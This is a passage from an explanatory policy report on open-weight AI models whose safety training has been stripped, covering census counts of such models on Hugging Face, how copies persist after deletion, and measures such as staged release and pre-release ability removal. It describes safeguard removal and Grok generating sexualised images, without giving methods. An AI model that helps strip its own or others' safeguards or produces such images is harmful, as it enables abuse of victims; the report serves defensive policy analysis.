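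Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face removed one model whose maker had marketed it for cyberattacks. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed, and many were still there in November. Judging these models is harder than judging a tool for undressing people, since security researchers also use models that will discuss attacks.

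### Altered models and their copies

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) is a census of Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 models from which someone had deliberately removed the safety training, and 8,164 repackaged copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers, or about 2.4 copies for each uncensored model.

If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies therefore usually stay available under other accounts, and some are on other sites. The number of copies per model varies widely, however. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies, an average of more than nine each, while the rest average about two. Some altered models may have no copies at all, and deleting those could work.

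Copying is also more concentrated than altering. At least 1,055 accounts produced altered models, but three accounts made 52% of the copies. A platform could therefore reduce the supply more by acting against a few busy copiers than by pursuing hundreds of producers. The reduction might not last, since other people could take over the copying. One of the three accounts has already disappeared from Hugging Face, and the supply continued.

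The totals are approximate. 10a Labs had an AI model sort the search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. The census counts entries on the site, so some entries may contain the same weights, and it leaves out private collections and several other sites. An altered model is not necessarily a tool for crime. Of 1,643 published applications that used such models, 10a Labs classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

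*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that models for making sexual images persist in the same way. Of the models that members of one online community shared through an archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available. The share is probably lower for such models in general, because the archive exists to preserve what other sites remove. The study concludes that platforms should focus on stopping harmful models before publication.

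### What a steward can still do

Refusing support takes a steward little effort and does not conflict with any licence. It works only while users need the project's help, as they did with the deepfake software. Today, someone moderators turn away can often find a ready-made tool on a website, or ask an AI model how to set one up. Refusal also depends on the steward knowing what the person intends.

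A steward can also forbid people from using the official name for altered versions. BigScience's licence gives users no right to use its names or logos, or to suggest that it endorses their work. This restriction matters to a company that wants customers to trust its version of a model, but much less to someone looking for a model without safeguards, who has no reason to care whether the original developers approve.

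Staged release gives a steward more control. The steward first lets people use the model only on its own servers, watches for abuse and fixes weaknesses, and publishes the weights later if at all. In 2022, OpenAI kept its image generator DALL-E 2 on its own servers and filtered requests and results. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. But keeping a model on its own servers helps only if the company uses that control to limit abuse. xAI also ran Grok on its own servers, and in January 2026 Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour.

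None of the developers of the ten video generators reported a staged release. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that staged release burdens small developers and academics more than large companies. It is also hard to enforce on a model that volunteers train on their own machines, because anyone with a full copy of the weights could publish them before the trial period ends.

Safeguards that developers build in before release do not require the steward to monitor anyone afterwards. Developers can filter the training data or train a finished model to lose an ability. Many methods for removing an ability are brittle, but Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method for image generators that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. Developers could test their safeguards by trying to remove them, as an attacker would, but none of the ten reported having done so.

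### The case for modest friction

A determined person can still misuse the model despite all these measures, which was the deepfake project leaders' reason for doing so little. The argument for using them anyway is that many abusers are not determined. One member of the project told Widder and colleagues that people who want to make deepfake pornography mostly care about the result, not how the software works. He thought a built-in restriction would stop a lot of them, though not the very good programmers. Widder said on the podcast that preventing even 10% of the harm would matter to the women it spared.

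Kamachee and colleagues add that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare the problem with online piracy, which is still possible for anyone with some effort. One study they cite concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who can't easily pirate a film can buy it, whereas someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute.

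The census gives more direct evidence that effort matters. People produced about 89 altered models a month until late 2025, when new software automated most of the work and the rate rose to about 338. Better open models and growing demand may explain part of the rise, but the change was sudden, and the new software accounted for over half of the new models. The number of applications built on altered models also rose when those models became easier to install, before the surge in supply.

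The same figures show a weakness in the speed-bump argument, which assumes that every user has to get past the safeguard. One skilled person can remove it and share the result for everyone else to download. A safeguard therefore has to be hard to remove, and hosting sites have to make the altered copies hard to find. Thousands of models moved to Hugging Face because of Civitai's ban, but casual users who did not know where they had gone would still have had to look for them.

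How much this friction helps depends on the harm. Sexual deepfakes are made by many people, each of whom targets a few victims, so discouraging the careless ones prevents real abuse. Friction protects much less against the misuse of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because one skilled and patient person could be enough.
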